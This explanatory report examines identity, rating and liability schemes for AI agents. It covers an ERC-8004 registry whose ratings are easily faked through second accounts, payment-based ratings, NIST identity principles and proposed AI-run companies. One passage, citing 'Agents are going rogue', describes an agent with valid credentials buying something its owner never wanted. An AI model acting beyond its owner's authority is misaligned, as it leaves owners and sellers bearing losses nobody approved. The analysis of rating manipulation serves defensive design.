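| System | What it records | Who could abuse it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | That the caller knows a secret string | Anyone who steals or borrows the key | Common |
| Signed credential | Who vouches for an agent and what it may do | An agent whose issuer is careless or dishonest | On sale, with standards unfinished |
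| Open registry | A name, an owner's account and a link to a description | Anyone who registers many names | In use since January 2026 |
| Open ratings | Scores from other accounts | Anyone with a second account | In use since January 2026 |
| Ratings based on payments | Who paid whom | Anyone willing to spend enough | Research |
| Company run by AI | Human owners and the company's assets | Owners who hide behind others | Proposal |

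The open registry that Xiong and colleagues studied follows a standard called ERC-8004 and runs on several blockchains. Most of its entries were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description and at least one working address. Each name is a digital token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could acquire a name together with its past ratings.

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from a second account. Raters don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and about 99% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. Posting a rating costs a median of 5.5 cents on the Ethereum blockchain and 0.27 cents on Base, a cheaper blockchain. The registry also allows scores of any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

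Xiong and colleagues looked for fake raters by tracing which account first sent money to each rater. They flagged 59% to 91% of raters, depending on the blockchain. Some of these raters may be genuine, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same source. On the Base blockchain, removing the flagged raters would leave 87% of rated agents with no ratings.

The standard's designers did not intend the plain average as a measure of trust. They warn that fake accounts can distort it, and expect users to choose whose ratings to count. This would require a system for rating the raters, which nobody had yet built. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting each rater's influence, and giving weight to raters who can prove a transaction.

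*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers using data from 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. Ranking sellers by sales doesn't work, because an operator can inflate sales by paying himself through his own accounts. *Anduin* traces chains of payments outward from sellers that a buyer already trusts, much as Cheng and Friedman's rating systems follow chains of trust. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

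On Base, ten fake ratings cost 2.7 cents. If registering a new name costs less than about six cents, a cheat can replace a ruined reputation for less than the average payment in Ramji and colleagues' data. Their result depends on simulated attackers, and real attackers may find cheaper methods. The researchers also work for Circle, which has a commercial interest in digital payments.

Even an accurate rating doesn't determine how much a buyer should risk. *AgentValve* (2026) objects that turning a score directly into a payment puts no limit on the amount at risk. It limits payments by the trust that flows through a network, so fake accounts behind a seller cannot raise the limit that honest agents extend to that seller. The model of borrowing in Lima limits loans in the same way.

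### Finding someone to hold responsible

Ratings are less vulnerable to invented identities if the identity system ties every agent's name to a verified person or firm, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes. Others can then see when many favorable ratings come from agents with the same owner.

Current practice is far from this. Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to a service. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 46% of more than 1,600 technical leaders said they still used shared keys. When agents share a key, a victim cannot tell which of them was responsible. The same article reports a test in which about 80% of websites let agents with false identities through. Both figures come from companies that sell related products. Google, Visa and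 Mastercard have launched schemes for payments by agents, but the article calls the identity of the agents behind those payments a gap.

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agent identity. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not yet meet all ten. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

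Sceptics point out that an agent's name doesn't show what its owner asked it to do. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, describes a gap between identity and authority. An agent with valid credentials may still buy something its owner never wanted, and the seller then has to decide whether to blame the agent's name, its owner or nobody. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that standards engineers disagree about whether to adapt existing tools or start again, though most favour adapting them.

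People can also rent out their verified identities. If a stranger will lend his name for $20, a fresh identity costs $20, which would deter the theft of a nine-cent payment but not of a car. When the stakes are higher, participants need to have something more valuable to lose.

Assets are one answer. In the same Biometric Update report, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that buyers currently rely on credit card rules for protection against fraud by agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a company that AI agents run and humans own. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and would have to disclose its owners publicly. Since agents need computing power to do anything, the proposal expects them to hold it through such companies, where a court could seize it.

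A court would then not need to decide which copy of an agent had cheated. But it could take only what the company owns, so an operator could put a risky agent in a company with almost no assets. Trading partners would have to check a company's assets as well as its record.
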